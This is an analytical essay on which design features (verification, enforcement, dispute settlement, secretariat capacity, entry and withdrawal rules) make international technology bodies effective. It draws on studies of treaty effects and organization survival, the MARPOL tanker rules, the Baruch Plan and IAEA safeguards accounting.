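# Design Features That Separate Effective International Technology Bodies from Symbolic Ones

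## What counts as influence, and which design choices are in question

International technology bodies are the organizations, committees and treaty systems through which states jointly govern technical matters such as nuclear material, aircraft, industrial chemicals or mail. States have founded them since the nineteenth century. Some change what governments and companies do, while others meet and publish with little visible effect, and some have closed. Scholars still disagree about how much of that difference comes from the rules states wrote and how much from politics outside the drafters' control.

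Staff size does not measure a treaty's influence, as two bans on weapons of mass destruction show. The chemical weapons treaty has a standing organization in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose draft staffing plan for 2025 lists 471 posts, 103 of them on inspection teams (OPCW, 2024). The biological weapons treaty has no such organization, only a support unit that member states enlarged from three staff to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Yet biological weapons have stayed rare for half a century, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the treaty with a major part in that.

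### Output, outcome and impact

Governance researchers commonly split a body's effects into three steps, which *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* sets out. Output is the body's own activity, such as rules, reports and meetings. A technical standard published by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, is an output. Outcome is a change in how the people or organizations concerned behave, as when a government hires more flight-safety inspectors because international auditors told it that it had too few. Impact is a change in the problem that the body exists to deal with. The usual example is the ozone layer, which industrial chemicals were destroying. According to *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, earlier research counts the ozone agreements as a rare success,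 because ozone depletion no longer poses an imminent threat, and places the biodiversity and climate agreements at the opposite end of the scale.

An international body may fail to change behavior, as when manufacturers ignore a published standard. It may also change behavior without reducing the problem much, as when governments obey a rule that is too weak. And a problem may shrink for reasons unrelated to the body, such as the invention of a cheaper and safer product.

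Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, describes effectiveness as the degree to which arrangements solve the problems that led states to create them, and notes that scholars disagree substantially about how effective environmental ones are. This defines effectiveness by impact, which is what people ultimately care about but is also the hardest step to trace back to a particular body, since weather, markets and inventions also affect the result. Outcome, meaning a change in behaviour, is a more practical test. An effective body, then, is one that changes what states or companies do, compared with what they would have done without it. A symbolic body produces meetings or texts but changes little behaviour. The comparison is hard to make because nobody can observe what would have happened without the body.

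How long a body survives is a poor measure of its influence. A body can last for decades because membership requires little, or because governments that would dislike a stronger forum are content with a weak one. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) notes that the countries that generate most patents chose to take patent rules to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where enforcement was better, rather than to the World Intellectual Property Organization, which seems the obvious home for them. The older organization continued anyway. The paper also argues that states will abandon an institution unless they gain something from it in the long run, so survival is evidence of some benefit to members, though the benefit may be no more than a place in the discussions. Nor does closure show that a body had little influence. Commodity agreements,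 which regulate trade in goods such as coffee, typically lapse after five to seven years unless members renegotiate them, and one that ended on schedule may have changed a good deal while it ran.

### Six design features

A design feature is a choice that negotiators write into a treaty, statute or budget. Six matter most here, and each works and can fail in its own way.

Verification checks whether a party is doing what it promised, using evidence other than its own word, such as inspections, satellite images, customs records or laboratory samples. It helps deter cheating, because a state that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. It also reassures states that are willing to keep their promises but may stop if they suspect that others have stopped. Koremenos and colleagues add that a central source of information helps states tell a deliberate breach from one with a good excuse,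 so that they don't retaliate against a partner in difficulty. Verification fails when inspectors may visit only the sites a state declares, or when forbidden work looks the same as permitted work. It can then do harm, because a clean report on the declared sites can draw suspicion away from undeclared ones.

Enforcement penalizes a party for breaking the rules, for example through lost trade, lost votes or sanctions. Suppose a state gains 3 a year while everyone keeps a treaty and 1 a year once the treaty has collapsed. If it cheats, it gains 5 in that year, and the treaty then collapses for good. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight the state gives to a gain one year away compared with the same gain today. The state does at least as well by keeping the treaty if *d* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If the gain from cheating rises to 9, the threshold becomes (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75,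 so only a more patient state will comply. A penalty of 4 for cheating brings the threshold back to 0.5. Koremenos and colleagues use this threshold to measure how severe an enforcement problem is.

Somebody has to impose the penalty, and most international organizations specify the permitted punishments but leave members to apply them at their own expense. Koremenos and colleagues observe that this arrangement holds only if members have an incentive to act. A country whose factories depend on the violator's exports has a strong incentive to do nothing.

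In dispute settlement, a body or court rules on a disagreement between parties about the treaty. At the WTO, a panel decides whether a member broke the trade rules, and if so, the injured member may retaliate up to a set limit. Because the retaliation is officially approved, other members can recognize it as a response rather than a new offence, which helps keep one dispute from setting off others. Koremenos and colleagues wrote in 2001 that states typically obeyed these rulings even though the WTO had no power to enforce them. Such a procedure is useless if governments bring no cases because they don't want to accuse a partner in public. A powerful member can also disable it, as happened when the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019 after the United States had blocked new appointments.

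The secretariat is the permanent staff of an international body, and its capacity is the money, skill and authority available to that staff. A secretariat can do once what every member would otherwise do separately. The International Monetary Fund collects and publishes figures on its members' international payments so that members need not gather each other's. The work saved grows quickly with membership. Ten states dealing with each other one to one would have 45 relationships to manage, and 190 states would have 17,955.

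In its budget decision for 2026–2027, OPCW (2025) called on 32 member states to clear overdue contributions and warned that late payment affects its programme. Member states can also weaken an organization by interfering in its work. Lall (2017), in *Beyond institutional design*, argues that the main obstacle to good performance is states that use organizations for narrow national ends, more than officials who go their own way, and that organizations with freedom to set policy should therefore do better. Governments are slow to grant that freedom partly because they tend to worry more about an agency wasting money and extending its own authority.

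A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, usually after a set number of states have ratified it (formally consented to it). This threshold protects early joiners from having to give something up while their rivals keep it. If the threshold is too high, a few holdouts can delay the treaty for everyone, and if particular named states must ratify, any one of them can block it. With too low a threshold, the treaty starts promptly but may bind only states that had nothing to give up.

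A withdrawal clause is the treaty article that sets out how a party may leave and how much notice it must give. It can make a treaty stronger, because a government that knows it can leave will accept duties it would otherwise refuse. Koremenos and colleagues make a related point about voting: a state without a veto may lose some votes, but the right to leave limits how much it can lose. The notice period gives the other members time to persuade the departing state to stay or to prepare for its exit. If the notice is short, a state can take the benefits of membership, such as technology, and then leave when it is ready to break the rules. If the treaty allows no exit, wary states may never join.

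### Why states choose one design over another

Koremenos and colleagues argue that states use institutions to further their own goals and so fit the design to the problem, which would explain why states don't choose the strong version of every feature. They call this rational design. They compare institutions on five dimensions: who may join, how many issues the institution covers, how many tasks a central body performs, who controls decisions, and how easily the arrangement adapts. Verification, dispute settlement and a capable secretariat all fall under the third dimension. They compare problems by the conflict over who gets what, the temptation to cheat, the number of states involved, and uncertainty about what others are doing, what they want or how the world works.

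From these they derive a set of conjectures. Central bodies should grow stronger when states cannot see what others are doing, when more states take part and when states gain more from cheating. Membership should become more restrictive when cheating is a serious temptation. Technical standards are an easy problem because a state that departs from a shared standard mostly hurts itself, so no enforcement is needed. Arms agreements are a hard problem when a surprise attack could paralyse the other side. On this view, a small staff with no powers may be the right design for an easy problem, and ranking bodies by their legal powers would underrate it.

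The theory has some merit, but it explains some cases better than others. Koremenos and colleagues cite chemical and biological weapons together as an area where states may be unable to tell whether others are keeping an agreement. By their conjecture, both bans should have acquired a strong central body, but only the chemical weapons ban did. Each conjecture assumes that other things are equal, and here they may well not have been. The BWC Implementation Support Unit describes biological weapons as relatively easy to conceal, which makes inspection less rewarding. Still, with this many variables, one can find a reason for almost any design after the event. Koremenos and colleagues also concede that many attempts at design fail, because states misread their circumstances or misjudge how others will respond, and that concern for sovereignty may keep central powers low in all areas.

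Two older schools reject the premise. Realists, who explain world politics by the power of states, see institutions as little more than tools of the powerful ones. Constructivists, who stress shared ideas, think institutions spread norms and so change what states want.

### The selection problem

If states do fit designs to problems, the selection problem makes it hard to measure what a design achieves. States choose which treaties to join and how strong to make them, so good compliance may show only that the treaty required little.

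In a hypothetical case, ten states each produce 100 tonnes a year of a hazardous solvent. Under a shallow treaty, each promises to produce no more than 100 tonnes. Under a deep treaty, each promises to cut production to 40 tonnes. Six do so, and the other four cut only to 80.

| | Shallow treaty | Deep treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per state | 100 tonnes | 40 tonnes |
| States that comply | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
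| Total production before | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| Total production after | 1,000 tonnes | 560 tonnes |

The shallow treaty had perfect compliance but did not change behaviour, while the deep one had disappointing compliance but coincided with a cut of 440 tonnes. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* lists three things that any measure of effectiveness has to consider: whether the rules suit the problem, how far actors carry them out, and how many actors they bind. A compliance rate measures only the second of these.

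Suppose the six compliant states had already found a cheaper substitute and would have come down to 40 tonnes without the treaty. The treaty then caused none of their cuts. Its whole effect is the 80 tonnes that the other four states cut, and those four are in breach. The table would look the same whether or not the treaty caused the six states' cuts.

States' decisions about whether to join a treaty also distort the evidence of its influence. Koremenos and colleagues note that states unwilling to give up the nuclear option have generally declined to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of signing and disobeying it. They see this as a benefit, since a demanding treaty shows which states are committed. But it also means that a treaty can have a good compliance record either because it changed states' behavior or because it attracted only states that would have complied anyway.

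The same confusion affects judgments about design features, and it can bias them in either direction. If states send inspectors mainly where they expect cheating, treaties with inspectors will have worse records than treaties without them. If states accept inspectors only where nobody meant to cheat, inspection will look more effective than it is. A correlation between strong rules and good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the rules worked without an estimate of how the same states would have behaved under weaker rules.

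Individual cases help because in a single body one can sometimes follow the steps from an inspector's report of a breach to a council vote to a change in a government's law. But a list of famous, surviving bodies would bring back the selection problem, because whatever they had in common would seem to explain their success. A fair set needs strong and weak bodies, including some that have closed. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors, while the biological weapons ban has none. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, relies on trade restrictions and a small secretariat, while the International Civil Aviation Organization audits safety and hears disputes. The nuclear test ban and the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, can be compared on their terms for joining and leaving. Three technology bodies with links to the United Nations have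 closed, and any feature they shared with the atomic agency was evidently not enough to keep a body open.

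## What studies of hundreds of treaties and organizations found

Several research teams have looked for patterns across large numbers of treaties and organizations. Some studied whether treaties achieved what their drafters wanted, while others studied which organizations survived. Survival is much easier to record but is weaker evidence of influence.

### Which treaties had measurable effects

The largest study of treaty effects appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues looked for all research that had measured a treaty's effect in numbers. Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that about 24,000 records yielded 224 studies, of which around 82 gave their results in enough detail to combine. Those covered 53 treaties. More than 250,000 treaties exist, so the sample is tiny, and it probably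 leans towards treaties that are prominent or have good data.

Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) published the plan for the review in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. They expected to find no randomized trials, because no government would let researchers assign treaties to it at random. The underlying studies therefore compare countries that joined with countries that did not, or the same countries before and after joining, and try to adjust for other differences. Pooling dozens of these studies averages out their chance errors but not the errors they share, and most share the selection problem that countries choose whether to join.

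The studies measured outcomes as different as carbon emissions and child labour, so the team needed a single scale. The 2016 plan was to divide each effect by the normal spread between countries. If a treaty cut child labour by 2 percentage points, and countries typically differ by 10, the effect would be 0.2, which by convention is small. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, describes a different scale for the finished study, the z-statistic, which divides an effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An effect of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 has a z of 2, and so does an effect of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.25. A high average z therefore shows that a type of treaty reliably had effects in the intended direction, but not how large they were.

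Only treaties on trade and finance passed this test. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security, the team found no measurable effect on average, though Poirier and Hoffman allow that some of these treaties may lack good studies. A few results were the opposite of what the treaties intended. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child afterwards had worse human rights practices and more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments won diplomatic credit for signing and faced few consequences. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, was associated with less child labour.

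The team then tested four mechanisms in treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with larger effects. The definition of enforcement is fairly broad and covers any treaty that provides for a specific consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Poirier and Hoffman therefore advise that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

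Because of the selection problem, the correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion. Also, even if none of the four mechanisms had any effect, testing each at the usual 5% level would show an apparent benefit for at least one of them by chance about one time in ten.

Two of the team's other results fit badly with the idea that sanctions are what make treaties effective. The first is that effects were larger when measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier takes this as a sign that the negotiation itself matters, through publicity and contact between governments. Sanctions can't be applied before a treaty is in force, so either governments change course in anticipation or they sign when they are already changing course. In the second case, the treaty would have caused little of the change.

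The other awkward result is that trade treaties worked with or without an enforcement clause. Trade partners may not need one, because a tariff is visible at the border, the exporter who pays it complains at home, and the injured country can raise its own tariffs in reply. If so, these treaties were enforced in practice, and anyone who codes treaties by their text will miss that enforcement. The trade result isn't entirely settled either. Estimates of how much the WTO raised trade are positive on average, but they vary widely and some are negative.

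The size of the negotiating forum also seemed to matter. Treaties from large forums had weaker effects, and Nautilus quotes Poirier as saying that those negotiated by fewer than about five countries did better. This may be because seeking consensus among many states tends to dilute a text, but small groups are also more likely to consist of states that already agreed.

Some lawyers would dispute the emphasis on sanctions. Foster and Voigt (2024), in *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties*, suggest that the in-house procedures many recent treaties have set up to help members comply may work better than legal proceedings between states. The pooled results for complaint and oversight mechanisms don't support this, but an average over every kind of oversight can't rule out that some kinds work. Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater take a gloomier view of environmental treaties, describing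 many meetings and decisions with little real-world impact. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* summarizes their 2025 commentary in *Nature*, which followed the collapse of UN talks on plastics that August. Their view agrees with the 2022 averages, though it is an expert judgement and not a new measurement.

### Oversight and inspection

The study's result on oversight and transparency doesn't show that verification fails. None of its six policy fields is technology, and the mechanisms it pooled differ greatly from inspection. In a human rights treaty, oversight usually means that a committee of experts reads reports that governments write about themselves. Arms inspectors take samples and install sealed cameras, so the poor record of such committees is little guide to what inspectors can do.

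Verification and enforcement may also depend on each other. A sanction requires a finding that someone broke the rules, and a finding without consequences does little to deter cheating. Average effects estimated separately for each mechanism cannot show how the two would work together.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the obvious verified arms treaty to study because it has inspectors and nearly universal membership. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why statistics give no firm answer about the treaty's effect. Few countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so recoding a handful of events can overturn a result. The deeper difficulty is that states with very different intentions all join the treaty.

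A country appears in the data as a member whether it never wanted nuclear weapons, gave them up because of the treaty, or joined as cover for a secret programme. Unless researchers can tell these cases apart, they can't say how much of the members' restraint the treaty caused. CSIS calls such cases "Fundamentally Unidentified Questions", a term from the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke for questions that no analysis of the available data can settle. This picture also conflicts with the view of Koremenos and colleagues that states keen to keep a nuclear option mostly stayed out of the treaty.

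Treaties may have an effect even when it is hard to measure. *Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that states do not join treaties at random, and adds that it would be strange if they did. It argues that commitment is burdensome, so generally only governments that intend to comply will make it.

### Which organizations survive

Counting organizations is easier than measuring their effects. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organizations that states created between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 (39%) had ceased to exist. A follow-up, *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), puts the number at 216. Technical bodies survived comparatively well, and security organizations were more than twice as likely to end. Outside shocks such as war were a leading immediate cause of death, especially for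 bodies that were new, had few members or lacked a central structure.

These totals include organizations that merged into another body or were replaced by a successor. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, separate those outcomes from death. They drew 150 organizations at random from 534, balanced by region and policy field, and added six prominent ones where the draw had missed them. They count an organization as dead once it has fewer than three members, holds no plenary for ten years or loses its secretariat, unless another body takes over its work. By 2014, 89 of the 150 were still alive, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and 9 had merged into another organization. If replacements and mergers count as failures, about 41% had failed, close to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's share, but only 24% had died. The replaced group includes the General Agreement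 on Tariffs and Trade, and few people would call its conversion into the WTO a failure.

Debre and Dijkstra used a Cox model, a standard tool in medical research for comparing how long patients live. It estimates how much each characteristic of an organization multiplies its risk of ceasing to exist in a given year, if it has survived until then. The risk in year *t* is a baseline shared by all organizations, multiplied by exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …), where each *x* is a characteristic and each *b* its coefficient. For staff, *x* is 1 if the secretariat has more than 50 permanent employees and 0 if it has fewer.

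In the model for 1945 to 2014, the staff coefficient is −2.22. Since exp(−2.22) is about 0.11, organizations with large secretariats have roughly a ninth of the annual risk of death of those with small ones, with the other characteristics held equal. If a small organization had a 2% risk every year, it would have a 64% chance of dying within 50 years, compared with about 10% for a comparable large one.

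The table shows this result alongside those for withdrawal clauses and for what Debre and Dijkstra call institutionalization, which is higher in organizations that have ways to settle disputes or coerce members. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from their coefficients and standard errors.

| Feature and outcome, from Debre and Dijkstra | Coefficient | Risk relative to bodies without it | Plausible range |
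|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 staff, death, 1945–2014 | −2.22 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.59 |
| More than 50 staff, death, 1815–2014 | −1.46 | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.80 |
| Withdrawal or escape clause, death, 1945–2014 | 0.34 | 1.40 | 0.50 to 3.91 |
| Institutionalization, death, 1945–2014 | −0.29 | 0.75 | 0.24 to 2.33 |
| Institutionalization, replacement, 1945–2014 | −1.68 | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.86 |

Over the full two centuries, the staff advantage shrinks to a reduction in risk of about a quarter, and the uncertainty ranges are wide in both periods. The model has a dozen terms but only 36 deaths, or three per term, and statisticians often want around ten.

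The staff figures are also weak. Exact numbers exist for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the gaps are among those that failed. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organization as small when the literature gave no hint of a sizable bureaucracy. This is a reasonable guess, but an obscure organization that failed in 1930 will have left fewer records than one that still exists, so some of the link between small size and failure may come from the coding.

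A large secretariat may be a result of political support rather than the reason an organization survives. Governments give large staffs to organizations they value, and they don't close organizations they value. If so, hiring fifty people would not give an organization the same protection. Debre and Dijkstra concede that there is a good argument for this and don't take a side. They give some examples of staff making a difference, such as the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, which lobbied other donors for money after the United States stopped funding it in 2018. The deaths of large organizations in their sample lend some support to the view that political support matters more. Of the four that died, three (the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and the Soviet bloc's trade council) ended because of upheavals such as the Second World War or the end of the Cold War. The exception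 was the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, a computing body.

Organizations with more members don't always have more staff. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, had 13 employees in this data. A plant and animal health organization founded by eight Latin American states had 300.

Neither withdrawal clauses nor amendment clauses had a significant effect on survival. This surprised Debre and Dijkstra, since drafters include such clauses to help a treaty outlast shocks. The finding deserves less weight than it usually gets, because although nobody has detected an effect, the range in the table is compatible with a clause that halves the risk of death and with one that nearly quadruples it. Only around a quarter of the organizations lacked such clauses, since treaties tend to copy one another, and this left few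 cases for comparison.

Dispute settlement and coercive powers were associated with less than a fifth of the risk of replacement by a successor, but had no clear link with an organization's death. Governments seem reluctant to renegotiate elaborate arrangements, but the effort they put into building them doesn't stop them from abandoning an organization they no longer want.

### Staying open and doing the work

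Julia Gray, in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), looked for signs of activity in international economic organizations to try to distinguish those doing useful work from those merely surviving. About half were alive and working, and around a tenth were dead. Nearly four in ten were what Gray calls zombies, which still exist and hold some meetings but make little progress on their mandates. Gray links vitality to the quality of a secretariat's staff and its freedom to make policy. Zombies come close to symbolic bodies, although an active organization could also fail to change anyone's behaviour.

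Lall studied about fifty organizations and argued that interference by member states does most of the damage to their performance. Lall distinguished autonomy on paper, as set out in voting rules and mandates, from autonomy in practice, meaning how far staff set the agenda and run programmes without governments intervening. Only autonomy in practice was associated with better performance. Organizations gained it by forming alliances with charities, businesses and other partners who would defend them, and by doing work that governments find hard to monitor.

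If that is right, drafters can write independence into a statute and still not get it. But Lall's performance scores come from assessments by donor governments, which may already trust an organization and therefore both rate it highly and leave it alone. Lall supports the statistics with a close comparison of three food security institutions, which reduces this doubt but doesn't remove it.

Voting rules are easier for drafters to control. Thomas Sommerer and colleagues, in *Decision-Making in International Organizations* (2022), followed 30 organizations from 1980 to 2011 and found that yearly output of decisions grew faster in those that could decide by majority. In Debre and Dijkstra's survival data, however, majority voting raised the risk of death at first and lowered it later, and in their model the two effects cancel out at about 13 years. Of 60 organizations with majority voting, 12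 died, on average at 15 years old. A plausible explanation is that outvoted members are most tempted to give up on an organization before stable coalitions form. None of this shows that members obeyed the decisions, which would be the first step toward influence.

*Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (Böhmelt, 2026) looks for a link between how well organizations perform and the environmental problem itself. It compares Lall's ratings of six environmental organizations between 2008 and 2018 with fine-particle air pollution in member countries, and finds that higher ratings went with cleaner air. The journal's reviewers, commenting on a draft, were divided on how much this proved. One saw no reason to think the statistical models had dealt with self-selection, and asked whether there were really only six observations. Another noted that three of the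 six organizations, including the fund attached to the ozone treaty, do not exist primarily to reduce this kind of pollution. The second objection seems to me more damaging.

If membership in an organization that does not work on air pollution is still associated with cleaner air, something else about the members probably explains part of the pattern. Böhmelt uses the word "correlates" in the published title rather than a causal term.

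### When members leave

States leave international organizations less often than headlines suggest. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 organizations since 1945. States tended to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, or when other members had already left. Nationalist politics at home explained little. In later work on a larger set of organizations, they found that withdrawals seldom cause an organization to end.

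On 14 November 1936, Germany withdrew from the conventions behind four river commissions, for the Danube, the Elbe, the Oder and the Rhine. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, the first three never met again, while the Rhine commission still operates and is the oldest international organization in modern history. Germany left all four on the same day, so its exit alone cannot explain why one survived.

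Losing a member's funding may threaten an organization more than losing that member's vote. When the United States stopped contributing to UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 2011, it remained a member, but the agency faced a budget crisis. Debre and Dijkstra cite research finding that UNESCO's own staff were at the forefront of the response. A withdrawal clause does not protect against this, because a government can stop paying without withdrawing.

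### Two rules in one treaty

Comparisons between treaties, or between members and non-members, face the selection problem. Ronald Mitchell avoided much of it in *Regime Design Matters* (1994) by comparing two sets of rules that the same states had adopted to limit the same kind of pollution.

Oil tankers used to sail home with seawater in their empty cargo tanks to stay stable, and crews also washed the tanks with water. Before taking on the next cargo, they pumped the oily mixture into the sea. Governments had limited these discharges since 1954, and in 1969 they agreed that a tanker could release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile and no more than one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity per voyage. States negotiated the MARPOL treaty in 1973 and revised it in 1978, keeping discharge limits and adding equipment rules. Large new crude tankers had to have separate ballast tanks that never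 hold oil. Existing ones could instead fit a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil, which leaves less residue.

Crews widely ignored the discharge limits, but by 1991 more than nine in ten of the tankers subject to the equipment rules had the required equipment. Based on cost, one would expect the opposite, because separate ballast tanks make a ship more expensive to build, take up space that could carry cargo, and bring the owner no return. Rising oil prices might explain some of the equipment for washing tanks with crude oil, which recovers oil the owner can sell, but they can't explain the ballast tanks.

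Mitchell argues that violations of the equipment rules were easier to detect and punish than illegal discharges. To punish a discharge, somebody had to spot the slick, trace it to a ship and usually persuade the country where the ship was registered to prosecute. Those countries had little interest in prosecuting, and fines were low. But a missing ballast tank is obvious to the shipyard, the private societies that certify ships, the insurer and any port inspector who checks the papers. MARPOL also allowed port authorities to detain a ship that lacked the required equipment, which costs the owner money every day and doesn't depend on a foreign court.

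This is better evidence than a comparison of different treaties. Suppose the compliance of a state's ships with a rule is the sum of the state's general willingness to comply, which nobody can observe directly, and the effect of the way the rule works. When two treaties have different members, the gap in compliance between them includes a gap in willingness. Comparing two rules in the same treaty removes willingness, because it is the same for both, and largely removes the effects of oil prices, the shipping market and the strength of environmental feeling.

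The equipment rules differed from the discharge limits in other ways. They came later, after governments had watched the discharge limits fail. The United States also passed a law in 1978 that imposed similar requirements on tankers calling at its ports, so owners who wanted American business had to meet them regardless of the treaty. Visibility and the threat of detention were introduced together, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more. The solution was available only because the pollution depended on a large piece of hardware that inspectors could find in port.

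Even so, the tanker case shows a limit of the pooled studies. A researcher who codes treaties by their text would enter MARPOL as a single treaty, averaging a rule that owners obeyed with one that crews ignored. The fields where the 2022 study found no measurable effect include maritime and environmental treaties.

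## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspections since 1957

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody used it to make weapons. An earlier, much more ambitious attempt to control atomic energy had failed, partly because governments could not agree on who would punish violators.

### The Baruch Plan

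On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created the UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. That June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up under conditions set out in his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would take control of the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make dangerous quantities of bomb material, and license and inspect less dangerous atomic activities.

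Letting only the Authority run enrichment plants would have simplified verification. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so an inspector at a nationally owned plant has to judge what its owners intend. Under the proposed rule, any plant run by someone else would have been a breach, and inspectors would only have had to find it.

Baruch also wanted governments to agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can veto a penalty, including one against itself. Baruch insisted that this veto should not apply to atomic offences. By his estimate, a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, and sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would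 be little time for argument.

The Soviet Union objected to losing the veto and to the order of the steps. Under the American plan, the United States would dispose of its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet counter-proposal, which the American ambassador in Moscow passed on to Washington (Smith, 1946), was to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones first, leaving the controls for later.

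The Commission adopted its report, including the veto ban, by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, *New York Herald Tribune*, 1946). The Security Council never put the plan into effect. The Commission stopped working in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet atomic test, and the General Assembly dissolved it in 1952.

It is unclear whether any wording could have saved the Baruch Plan. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, some of which call for an "IAEA for AI". These works attribute the plan's failure to the emerging Cold War, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy, American domestic politics, and Soviet suspicion that the plan would make American dominance permanent. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan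 for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

The veto clause probably mattered less than the quarrel over it suggests. To punish the Soviet Union or the United States for building bombs, other countries would have had to risk a war, and no voting rule would have made them willing. But the clause let Soviet diplomats cite the UN Charter as a respectable reason to reject inspections that they may not have wanted on any terms.

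### How safeguards work

The agency opened in 1957 without the power to take over dangerous plants. President Eisenhower had proposed in 1953 that it act as a kind of bank from which states could borrow nuclear material, but few of them wanted to take part, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. Its remaining role was inspection, which at first covered only particular items, usually a reactor or fuel that a supplier had sold on condition that the buyer accept checks.

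The NPT, in force since 1970, made IAEA inspection the general rule. The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals for the time being. All other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept checks on all their nuclear material. Hatz cites the view that this became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, an interest they had not shared in 1946.

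The agency's checks, called safeguards, begin with a declaration in which the state reports its nuclear material and the design of each facility. Inspectors then walk through each facility to check it against the design, since an extra pipe could be used to divert material.

Inspectors then check the accounts, a step the IAEA compares to a bank audit. They compare the plant's books with the state's reports and then check that the material is there. They count and weigh items, measure radiation, and send some samples to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles can show that somebody has enriched uranium further than the state has declared.

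Inspectors leave seals and cameras behind to monitor nuclear material between visits. A broken seal or a gap in the recording means somebody may have touched the material. In 2023 the agency had about 26,000 seals and 1,376 cameras in place, and could monitor 165 facilities remotely. It calls this unbroken monitoring "continuity of knowledge." If continuity is lost, inspectors have to measure everything again, and they may never learn what happened in the meantime.

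Each year the agency's staff draw a conclusion about every state with an agreement and report it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If a state can't explain a discrepancy, the Board can decide by majority vote, with no vetoes, that the state is not complying with its agreement. The Board can then cut off the agency's technical help and report the case to the Security Council, where any one of five states can block heavier penalties. This arrangement removed the veto that had defeated Baruch from decisions about whether a state is in breach, but kept it for punishment.

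### What accounting misses in a large plant

Accounting works well for a reactor, where fuel comes in rods that inspectors can count. It is much harder in a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, because the plutonium then flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid. The calculation is simple:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material would be zero, but in practice it never is. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If the measurements at a plant that size have an error of 1%, the uncertainty at the end of the year is 80 kg. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough that a bomb can't be ruled out, and the uncertainty is ten times that amount.

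Detection is harder still because inspectors can't accuse a government whenever the books are slightly off. If they want a 95% chance of detecting a theft and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, the theft has to be at least about 3.3 times the measurement error (taking the 1% as one standard deviation). The table shows what happens if the plant closes its books more often.

| Books closed | Plutonium handled in between | Error at 1% | Smallest theft that inspectors would reliably notice |
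|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| Once a month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Every 11 days | 242 kg | 2.4 kg | 8 kg |

Closing the books every 11 days seems to solve the problem only if a thief takes 8 kg at once. Somebody who removed a quarter of a kilogram in each period would have 8 kg within a year, and each theft would be a tenth of the measurement error. Averaging many readings doesn't always remove that error, because a scale may consistently read 1% high.

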